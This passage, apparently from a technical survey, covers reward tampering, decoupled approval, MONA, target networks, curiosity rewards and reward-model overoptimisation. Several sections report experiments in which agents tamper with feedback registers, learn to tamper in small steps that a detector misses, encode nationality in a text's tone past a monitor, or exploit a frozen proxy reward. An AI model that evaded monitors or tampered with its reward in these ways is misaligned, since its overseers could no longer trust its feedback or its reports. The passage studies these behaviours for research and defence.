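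An agent's behaviour can also shape the evidence when the agent gains nothing by it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately built a language model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". Raters preferred those answers for their quality, but the reward model fitted to the ratings also gave higher scores to answers for containing the word. Further training raised the share of answers containing it from 19.4% to 100%. The language model had written its answers before the reward model existed, so it had no reward to gain by slanting them. None of the remedies they tried fully solved the problem without making the answers worse.

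### Treating the intended reward as an unknown fact

Everitt and colleagues give two ways to build an uninfluenceable learning process, both of which produce an agent that prepares for what it may learn later. An agent that plans with its current reward function also gains nothing from steering that process, but it does not prepare for what it may learn.

With direct Bayesian learning, the agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; ψ*), where ψ* stands for the intended parameters. It does not know ψ*, so it starts with a prior belief and treats whatever the user provides as evidence:

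P(ψ* | data) ∝ P(ψ*) · P(data | ψ*, states, actions)

The agent's actions cannot change ψ*, which is a fixed fact about what the user wants. They can change the data, but in the causal diagram the data affect rewards only through the agent's own later actions, so the data are useful to the agent only for choosing those actions well. According to Claim 4, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This claim requires the three assumptions from the gridworld analysis, applied to the user's data instead of the reward parameters.

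On the board with rocks and diamonds, this agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's update is trustworthy. It would not change its estimate based on a source it knew to be unreliable.

Everitt and colleagues warn of a tempting mistake in programming this agent, which is to score every plan with the program's best guess at ψ* from the data so far. An agent programmed this way ignores future changes. A correct program works out what the agent would have learned by the end of each imagined future.

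### Asking what the reward function would have been

The second design uses a counterfactual reward function, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If an agent's task is to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it gains by writing one itself. If its task is to maximise the function the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by doing so, because what it writes is not evidence of what would have been there.

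In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, designers choose a fixed safe policy. The agent predicts which reward parameters the user would have set if that policy had been in control, and uses those parameters to score the states it actually reaches. Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 5) that, under the three original assumptions, the only instrumental goal this agent may have for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. On the board, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers the diamond.

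Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea with Q-learning on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money earns 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under R_D, and each turn subtracts 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent weights the two reward functions equally. Under the safe policy, the agent walks to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one. The table compares a standard agent with a counterfactual one in three situations.

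| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Value by its own estimate | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

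In the first two situations, where the answers are predictable, the standard agent either wastes four turns asking or avoids asking because the answer would lower its reward. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the right object. In the third situation, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and half the time he contradicts the mother.

### What uninfluenceable learning costs

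Direct Bayesian learning depends heavily on the likelihood, the assumed probability that a user with given wishes would provide given data. The agent never observes the true wishes, so it cannot learn this relationship within the model, and the designers must supply it. A common choice is to assume that people act approximately rationally to get what they want. This assumption fails when the agent has interfered with the data. Suppose an agent thinks the goal is equally likely to be rocks or diamonds, and assumes that the user names the right one 90% of the time. If it hears "rocks", it becomes 90% confident in rocks. But if it had pressured the user into saying "rocks" whatever the true goal was, the answer would carry no information and its confidence should have stayed at 50%.

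Kumar and colleagues note that many common likelihoods do not depend on the current state, so they cannot represent a user whose answers became unreliable because of something the agent did.

The counterfactual design does not require a specified likelihood if the agent can learn how the user updates the reward function and the same causes operate in the imagined world. But the agent may disregard a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. A direct learner can similarly disregard a useful correction if its likelihood leads it to judge the correction uninformative. Both designs can require a lot of computation.

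Under claims 4 and 5, the agent also has a reason to extract information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences. As a safeguard, they propose an agent that learns in one of these ways but plans as if nobody will change the learning process. It has no reason to resist such a change, so if the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function.

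### Asking about an action the agent did not take

These designs require the agent to model the user or an imagined world. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps standard learning algorithms and changes which action the feedback is about.

In their setting, a supervisor gives an approval score δ(s, a) for action a in state s. The score already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest expected approval at each step. This is known as myopic optimisation. The score reaches the agent through a channel it can disturb. If the agent asks about action k and its own action leads to state s′, it receives

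observed approval = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

where c(s′) is the corruption in the new state. Normally the agent asks about the action it takes. An action that leads to a large c(s′) then earns a high score for itself.

With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, a, and asks about the other, k. The update changes only the probability of k, in proportion to the score received:

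change in θ ∝ [δ(s, k) + c(s′)] · ∇ log π_θ(k | s)

The average of this update splits into two parts:

E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π_θ(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π_θ(k | s)]

The corruption separates into its own factor because c(s′) depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. The factor beside it is zero, because the probabilities of all possible queries always add up to 1:

E[∇ log π_θ(k | s)] = Σ_k ∇π_θ(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

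What remains is the update the agent would have received from honest approval.

Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. A deserves a score of 1 and B a score of 0, but taking B adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. The one-parameter policy from the first section chooses A half the time, so the gradient of its log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| Action taken | Action asked about | Observed approval | Contribution to the update |
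|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | +0.5 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 11 | +5.5 |
| B | B | 10 | −5.0 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average update is +0.25, towards A, the same as it would be without corruption. If the agent always asked about the action it took, only the first and last rows could occur. The average update would then be −2.25, and the agent would learn to choose B. The drawback of decoupling is that individual updates can be as large as 5.5 and point in the correct direction only on average.

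### The assumption about corruption

The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to the score for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. Some restriction on the corruption is unavoidable, since nobody can learn from a channel that always returns the same number. Their assumption rules out "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score only when the agent asks about those same actions. For example, a personal assistant might persuade its user to like one particular service.

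If B adds 10 only to questions about B, the average update in the example becomes −1, towards B. Decoupling still helps when B is rare. If q is the probability of B, the average update is q(1 − q)(1 − 10q), which points towards A when q is below 0.1. With the ordinary method, the average update is −9q(1 − q), which always points towards B. This fits the suspicion of Uesato and colleagues that guarantees may still hold when the policy seldom chooses self-aggrandizing actions.

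Independent sampling at each step is not enough for Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. When the policy prefers B, the agent takes B and asks about B more often. Inflated scores therefore coincide with questions about B, although the questions do not cause the inflation. Importance sampling corrects for this by dividing each update's step size by the probability of asking that question. The policy-gradient version already includes this division, since ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π.

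Uesato and colleagues ran each Q-learning method 100 times on the two-action example. The estimates favoured A on more than 80% of steps in 98 of the runs with the correction, in 15 without it, and in none when the agent asked about its own actions.

### Tests in REALab

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a three-dimensional simulator with no protected reward channel. A register stores feedback as the horizontal distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

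In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple is worth 10. The agent has to stand on a sensor to open the door to the large apple. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number in the register ever differed by more than 10 from the one the feedback program had written. Approval came from a network already trained on the true rewards, with no penalty for tampering.

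| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
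| Trained on protected rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with the switch to myopic approval, before any decoupling. An approval agent had no reason to make a detour for a register, but it picked one up when its route for gathering apples went past it. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, the rate fell to that of the agent trained on protected rewards, which had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. The true return hardly changed, and the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 is within the variation between training runs.

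The tampering detector failed because the agent trained against it. On a separate standard agent, the detector stopped 98% of episodes and missed no tampering. The agent that the detector penalized learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

A second apple-collecting task provides little evidence about decoupling because every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning. The approver in this task had learned to penalise tampering. Decoupled and ordinary approval differed most clearly in 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions each. Decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the approver's return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35%.

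Decoupling's success in REALab is encouraging because its assumption about corruption does not strictly hold there. But the blocks allow only crude tampering. Agents cannot, for instance, use them to permanently raise the score for one particular action, which is the kind of corruption decoupling handles worst. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues also had to place the registers near the apples because the agents otherwise never discovered that they could move the registers.

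Real supervisors would be harder to use than the trained network. The agents took roughly 100 million steps, and people cannot give that much feedback. People would also have to judge actions whose results they never see.

### Approval that does not depend on outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps myopic optimisation and approval but not the separately sampled question. It describes decoupled approval as similar to its own method but dependent on stronger assumptions. In MONA, the agent optimises only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, which the overseer must make without seeing what the step leads to.

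In one test, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch. With MONA, changing the stated nationality did not change the model's decisions.

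Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval score on an outcome instead of the overseer's judgement. A frozen model read the summary and made the decision, and the quality of that decision set the score. The hidden signalling returned because the frozen model also responded to the tone. Freezing the model removed any reason for the agent to coordinate with its own future behaviour, but the agent could still learn what influenced the model.

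Their causal analysis shows that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because an agent trained this way cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise, and they thought better monitoring was the more sensible first measure.

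## Target networks in Q-learning and curiosity rewards

Several of the REALab agents use Q-learning, which trains a network to predict future reward. Part of the target for each prediction is another prediction by the same network, so the target depends on the network's own parameters even when nothing can disturb the reward. The predictions can therefore grow without limit while the reward stays the same. Designers of game-playing agents dealt with this by computing that part of the target from a delayed copy of the network, called a target network. Curiosity rewards, which an agent receives for reaching situations that a network predicts badly, raise a similar problem, and their designers have also used frozen and delayed copies.

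### A learning target made of predictions

Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, often 0.99. An agent that knew Q exactly could act optimally by always picking the action with the highest value.

Q-learning estimates these values from single steps. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. If the estimates are right, Q(s, a) equals, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning target is therefore

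y = r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′; w)

where w stands for the weights of the network. Only r comes from outside. Building one estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping. The update moves the prediction towards the target by a step of size α:

w ← w + α · [y − Q(s, a; w)] · ∇Q(s, a; w)

The update applies a stop-gradient to y, even though y depends on w. Researchers call this a semi-gradient because it includes w's direct effect on the gap but ignores its effect through y.

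If Q is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, an update changes only one entry. A network shares its weights between states. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), explain that an update which raises Q in one state often raises it in the next state too. The target then rises along with the prediction. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the resulting divergence arises because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective.

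In their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the dangerous combination of bootstrapping, shared weights (function approximation) and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data that another policy collected. Each of the three is useful on its own, and Q-learning with a neural network has them all.

### The target network in DQN

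Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind built the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. It keeps two sets of weights. The live weights w change at every update, while the target comes from a copy, w⁻:

y = r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′; w⁻)

After every C updates, the program overwrites w⁻ with w. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 10,000 as an example value of C. Between copies, training is an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets.

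DQN also uses experience replay. It stores past experience and trains on random samples of it, because consecutive game frames are too alike to be good training data. Replay makes learning more off-policy, since the stored data come from older versions of the policy.

With the same architecture and settings for every game, DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. Performance fell when Mnih and colleagues disabled either the replay memory or the target network.

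Later methods for continuous control, beginning with DDPG in 2015, replaced the periodic copy with an exponential moving average of the network's weights. A common rate is 0.005, which moves the copy half a percent of the way toward the current network at each step. Moving averages are still used, for example in *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a method for training robots on long tasks with several subgoals.

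### Two states and one weight

A target network slows divergence but doesn't necessarily stop it. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a small example in 1997 that makes this easy to check. It has two states, and the agent always moves from the first to the second. A single weight w sets both estimated values, which are w for the first state and 2w for the second. Every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0.

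Take γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, and suppose that training updates only the first state. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, and the update gives

w ← w + 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 1.08w

The weight grows by 8% at each step. Raising the first state's value towards its target raises the target by 1.8 times as much, so the value never reaches it.

Now freeze the target at 1.8c, where c is a saved copy of w. Each step moves w a tenth of the way towards 1.8c, and w settles there. That is stable, but when the program refreshes the copy, c becomes 1.8 times as large and the process repeats. After m steps on one copy, the weight is

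w = c · (1.8 − 0.8 × 0.9^m)

At m = 1 the factor is 1.08, as before, and for large m it approaches 1.8. A moving average with a rate of 0.005 does not stop the growth either.

| Method | Growth of w | w after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Live target | × 1.08 per step | about 2.7 × 10^33 |
| Copy refreshed every 100 steps | × 1.8 per refresh | about 357 |
| Moving average, rate 0.005 | eventually × 1.0037 per step | about 68 |
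| Full gradient through the target | × 0.936 per step | practically 0 |

The delay changes the numbers enormously, and in a short training run it might hide the problem altogether. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018), which uses the same example, concludes that target networks are not enough to solve the deadly triad.

The example diverges because training doesn't update the second state enough. If that state leads back to itself, updating it multiplies w by 0.96, so two of these updates slightly more than undo one update of the first state. An agent learning from its own current behaviour would visit the second state often enough for w to shrink to 0.

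### Why this is not an incentive to tamper

In the two-state example, w grows for a different reason than the movable scores in the first section, which rose because a higher score was the objective. Here the reward is 0 whatever w is, so there can be no instrumental goal to raise w under the causal definition of Everitt and colleagues. The growth also doesn't require an agent that can choose between actions.

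The update reduces the gap between w and a target that it treats as fixed, and w grows only because the target then moves away. The update doesn't favor large values either, since it drives w towards minus infinity if w starts at −1. Inflated values usually hurt an agent because they can make it rank its actions incorrectly.

The maximum in the learning target causes a separate problem that resembles exploiting errors in the value estimates. Suppose three next actions are all worth 0 and the network estimates them at 1, 0 and −1. The errors average zero, but the target uses the highest estimate, so it is too high by γ. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and taking its value from another, which is less likely to overrate the same action.

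### Letting the gradient move the target

Leemon Baird proposed another remedy in 1995, which is to follow the full gradient of the squared gap, including the part that passes through the target. This is called the residual gradient. In the two-state example, the gap is 1.8w − w = 0.8w, and half its square is 0.32w². The gradient is 0.64w, so the update becomes

w ← w − 0.1 × 0.64w = 0.936w

The weight now shrinks towards the correct value of 0. Lowering w by 1 lowers the prediction by 1 and the target by 1.8, which narrows the gap between them. Following the gradient through the target does not inflate the target, because the objective here is to make the prediction and target agree, and the outside reward of 0 determines the value at which they can agree.

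The residual gradient gives wrong answers when the next state is random. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability. From B the episode ends with a reward of 1, and from C it ends with 0. Without discounting, the true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The residual gradient, applied to single observed steps, gives wrong values for B and C even though each state has its own entry in a table.

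| Values | A | B | C | Sum of squared gaps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Residual gradient | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A's value cannot match both B's and C's, so some gap remains even when every value is right. The residual gradient reduces this gap by pulling their values towards A's, even though the episode's ending gives their exact values. The semi-gradient avoids this mistake because it adjusts A's value to match what follows, without adjusting B's or C's to match A.

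Removing the bias requires two independently sampled next states for the same state and action, one for each factor in the gradient. A simulator can return to A and sample again, but a robot in the real world usually can't.

### When a delay does stabilise learning

Baird also designed a seven-state example in which ordinary updates diverge, but target networks can make this one converge. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) tested it in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* with a step size of 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The values diverged when they refreshed the target network every 1, 5 or 10 steps, but converged when they refreshed it every 500 steps or more.

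The usual version of Baird's example has eight weights for seven states, enough to match every frozen target exactly. If training fits each target completely, the errors shrink by a factor of γ at each refresh, as they would in a table. In the two-state example, a single weight sets both values, and a complete fit multiplies the error by 1.8. Fellows and colleagues therefore assume that the fully fitted method is stable, or add a regularisation term to make it stable, and then prove that a long enough period between refreshes gives convergence.

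Their guarantee applies to step sizes that do not shrink to zero. When the step size does shrink to zero, the live weights hardly move between refreshes, so the frozen target is almost the same as a live one. They show that if the ordinary method diverges under those conditions, the version with a target network does too. Practical systems usually keep the step size above zero, so the delay in updating the target can help.

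A long delay can also destabilise a method that works without one. Lee (2026) proves this in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, which covers value functions that are linear in their weights. Changing one sign in the two-state example shows how it happens. Let the second state's value be −2w. The ordinary update is now

w ← w + 0.1 × (−1.8w − w) = 0.72w

and it converges quickly. With a frozen copy, w heads for −1.8c, so a long period makes the weight swing between positive and negative values, each larger than the last. In this example, refreshing the copy every 11 steps still converges and every 12 steps does not.

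Lee's general result compares the extremes of using a live target and fitting each frozen target completely. If complete fitting passes Lee's stability test, so do all sufficiently long copying periods and all sufficiently small moving-average rates. But a copying period between the extremes may fail even when both extremes pass. The test is based on the worst possible sequence of updates, so failing it does not prove that a particular run will diverge.

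A target network can stabilise learning, but it does not make the final values more accurate. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows, for a related class of methods, that target networks change the path of the updates but not where they converge. If the network cannot represent the true values, the updates converge only to an approximation of them.

### How long to wait between copies

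Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) study the waiting time in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*. Their theory covers values stored in a table, where sharing weights is not a problem but random samples still make each update noisy. If E_n is the largest error at refresh n, then on average

E_(n+1) ≤ γ · E_n + η_n

where η_n is the error left by fitting the frozen target imperfectly. Early in training E_n is large, so a rough fit is good enough and frequent refreshes speed up learning. Later η_n dominates, and further progress requires a better fit and a longer wait.

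Weissmann and colleagues prove that the period between target network updates should grow geometrically, in proportion to γ^(−2n/3). At γ = 0.9, that makes each period about 7% longer than the last. Keeping the period constant requires more samples by a logarithmic factor. In experiments on a gridworld and the Lunar Lander simulation, learning sometimes failed entirely with short periods, was fast but then stalled with medium ones, and was slow but successful with long ones.

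Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) describe the same conflict as a trade-off between stability and recency. Their method, *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the delayed copy but gives more weight to experiences on which the copy and the live network agree. It raised the median peak score on ten Atari games by 38%, with less than 4% more running time.

### Divergence in Atari agents

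DQN works despite combining all three parts of the deadly triad, so van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often its values diverge. They trained variants on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They called any estimate beyond 100 soft divergence.

Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs when the live network both chose the next action and supplied its value. When the delayed copy chose the action and the live network supplied the value, the rate was 33%. The variants that took the value from the delayed copy were the most stable. Since the 33% variant corrects for overestimation but still uses a live target, the experiment separates the effect of overestimation from that of the live target, and both contribute to divergence.

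No run diverged without limit. Estimates often passed a million but usually came back below 100. The two-state example behaves the same way with a second trainable weight u that makes its values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values first rise sharply and then converge to 0. Larger networks showed more soft divergence in the Atari runs, contrary to what van Hasselt and colleagues had expected, although the two-state example suggests that flexibility helps a network recover. Looking several steps ahead before bootstrapping reduced soft divergence, because more of the target then consists of real rewards.

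### Learning without a target network

Target networks do not always help. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) tested target networks refreshed every 4, 64 and 256 updates on several small control tasks and found that they made plain Q-learning worse. The paper's method, QRC, corrects the semi-gradient with a second set of learned quantities and was stable over a wide range of step sizes.

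Another approach is to keep the delayed copy but stop using it as the target. Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022) show in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* that a target network implicitly penalizes changes to the values. They replace it with an explicit, tunable penalty for departing from the old predictions. The learning target can then use up-to-date values, and agents learned from fewer samples. In *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025), the target network follows the live one by gradient descent at every step, so designers don't have to set a copying period. This method performs about as well as standard DQN.

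Some recent methods remove the target network and stabilise learning by rescaling the signals inside the main network. CrossQ, which Aditya Bhatt and colleagues presented in 2024, does this for robot control with batch normalisation. PQN, presented the same year by Matteo Gallici and colleagues, uses a related rescaling called layer normalisation. It also replaces the replay memory with many copies of the game running in parallel. This makes its data much less off-policy, so PQN weakens two parts of the triad.

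### Rewards for prediction errors

In Q-learning the reward stays fixed and only the learning target moves, whereas a curiosity reward moves too. DQN did badly at *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to complete a long series of moves before scoring any points. One way to make an agent explore in such games is to add a reward for reaching situations it cannot yet predict.

A typical version uses an encoder φ, which turns a screen image into a short list of numbers called features, and a predictor g, which guesses the features of the next image:

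curiosity reward = ‖g(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

The policy learns to increase the predictor's error, while the predictor trains on the same experience to reduce it. As a place becomes familiar, its reward fades and the agent moves on. The reward is self-referential by design because the agent's actions supply the data that train the predictor, whose error determines the reward. An agent that planned over the entire training run could gain reward by preventing the predictor from learning, but ordinary training does not make the agent plan for changes in the predictor's weights.

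An encoder that also trains to reduce the prediction error can do so by discarding information, a failure called representational collapse. If the encoder φ gives the same output for every image, the error is zero everywhere. Suppose the features are w times the raw observation, and the predictor's guess is off by 1 in raw units. The squared error, which is the reward, is w², and each gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies w by 0.8. After ten steps the reward has fallen from 1 to about 0.01, although the predictor has learned nothing.

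In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues kept the encoder from producing constant features by training it to infer the agent's action from the images before and after the action, a task for which constant features are useless. The features can still drift during training, however, which changes the reward for the same event even if the agent and the predictor have learned nothing new about it.

In a 2018 study of 54 environments, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Pathak and others distinguished this unwanted drift from the improvement of the predictor, which a curiosity reward needs. An encoder with random, frozen weights, which cannot drift, did surprisingly well on many of the games, though learned features transferred better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

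The same study demonstrated a problem that freezing the encoder does not solve. The researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent could never predict the next picture, so the television kept producing reward and slowed the agent's exploration. This is exploiting, because the agent gets the reward without changing the scorer.

Some exploration rewards don't involve a predictor. Lyons and Herrmann used fixed formulas to reward simulated agents for different features of their surroundings. Agents rewarded for uncertain outcomes came to value open space, while those rewarded for bumping into walls, which serve as landmarks that help agents determine their position, valued the edges. An agent can therefore benefit from avoiding predictability when it needs to explore and from seeking it when it needs to find out where it is.

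### A fixed random target

Random Network Distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards, Amos Storkey and Oleg Klimov published in 2018, makes the frozen random network the thing to be predicted. A target network f starts with random weights and never trains. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce its output for the images the agent has seen, and the reward is the remaining error:

curiosity reward = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

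The error tends to be small on familiar images and large on new ones. The predictor cannot reduce it by making the features constant, because it has no influence on f. RND also removes one cause of the television problem, because the predictor receives the image whose features it must reproduce and does not have to predict the outcome of a random event. An endless supply of new images can still attract the agent until the predictor learns to generalise to them.

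RND averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. According to its developers, it was the first method to beat the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

A frozen target's random features may hardly react to a small object that matters in the game. The target also cannot adapt to the brightness or contrast of the images, so the inputs need careful rescaling. Even with the target frozen, the reward changes as the predictor learns.

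In 2024, Kai Yang and colleagues identified another weakness in RND. Before training, its error differs between states only because of the random starting weights, and later the error may not accurately reflect how often the agent has visited each state. Their method, Distributional RND, trains one predictor against several frozen random networks and uses the spread of those networks' outputs to estimate the number of visits.

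### A target that learns slowly

In BYOL-Explore, from Zhaohan Daniel Guo and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), an online network predicts learned features of future images from the agent's history and actions. The target features come from a copy of the network's encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the encoder's weights. The prediction error trains the online network and also serves as the curiosity reward, but no gradient passes into the copy. BYOL-Explore rescales both feature vectors to length 1, so the network cannot reduce the error by shrinking its features as in the example above.

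These measures remove the direct push towards collapse but do not rule it out, because constant features would still give an error of zero. The best evidence on the choice of target comes from BYOL, the image-recognition method that BYOL-Explore builds on. In 2020 Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues trained encoders against different targets and measured how well a simple classifier could label images from the resulting features.

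| Target for the encoder | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Frozen random network | about 19% |
| Moving average, β = 0.99 | about 72% |
| Live network with a stop-gradient | below 1% |

The encoder collapsed with a live target. Freezing the target prevented this, but the encoder then learned little. But the delay may not be essential. Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He reported in 2021 that a similar design learned good features from a live target with a stop-gradient, and collapsed without one. Researchers have since also used moving-average copies as teachers for language models.

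BYOL-Explore solved most of the tasks in DM-HARD-8, a set of 3D puzzles with rare rewards. Earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make any progress on these tasks. BYOL-Explore also exceeded human scores on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore.

Its reward still depends on predicting the future, so random events can distract the agent. In a follow-up, *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2023), Daniel Jarrett, Corentin Tallec and colleagues gave the predictor a learned summary of whatever was unpredictable about the outcome. Any remaining error reflects something the agent can still learn, so random noise earns little reward. This improved exploration in Atari games with added randomness and did not harm it in the ordinary versions.

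## Refreshing a learned reward model during training on human feedback

Few programs can grade an open-ended answer, so chatbot developers often train a network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the reward. This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy and the reward model have separate weights, and no gradient passes from the policy's objective into the reward model. The policy affects the reward model only through data, when the reward model trains on ratings of the policy's latest outputs. Even when the policy has no incentive to influence those ratings, designers have to decide how often to refresh the reward model and what data to use.

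### From comparisons to a reward

Typically a person sees a prompt x with two answers and picks the better one. The reward model R gives each answer a number, and a 1952 formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)]))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the model predicts that people pick the first about 73% of the time. The update widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 if the person picked the first answer, and narrows it in proportion to 0.73 if they picked the second. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the prediction, so, unlike with the movable scores in the first section, raising all scores equally doesn't improve the objective.

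Designers then usually freeze the reward model and train the policy to maximise

R(x, y) − λ · log[π_θ(y | x) / π_0(y | x)]

where π_0 is the policy before this stage. The average of the log ratio over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π_0. The reward model learned from answers like those of π_0, so the further the policy moves, the staler the scores become.

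### Endless rallies in Pong

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration. It trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. While the policy trained on the predicted reward, people compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward predictor was continually refitted to all the comparisons so far. Requests for comparisons became less frequent as training went on, because the predictor had to be good early but still needed new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

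In one variation, the predictor learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of training. It did poorly, even though the labels came from the game's true score and so contained no human error. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations the agent visits change during training, so a predictor fitted to early ones captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at *Pong* mostly misses the ball, which may be why the predictor learned more about losing points than about winning them.

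### Overoptimising a frozen reward model

*Pong* shows that a frozen scorer can fail, but not how quickly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large reward model standing in for people. Its "gold" scores counted as the intended reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller proxy models learned, and policies then trained against the frozen proxies. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

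R_gold(d) = d · (α − β log d)

Here α is roughly the benefit per unit of distance, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit as distance grows. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β·d*. At e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, the gold score is back where it started, and further training makes the policy worse than it was before training. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so a later, higher peak. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings.

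The proxy's weights never changed, so the whole decline in gold score comes from the policy exploiting the proxy. Random noise in the proxy would slow the rise in gold score but, under the paper's assumptions, could not reverse it. The paper attributes most of the decline to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

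More comparisons delay the decline, but at a steep price. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

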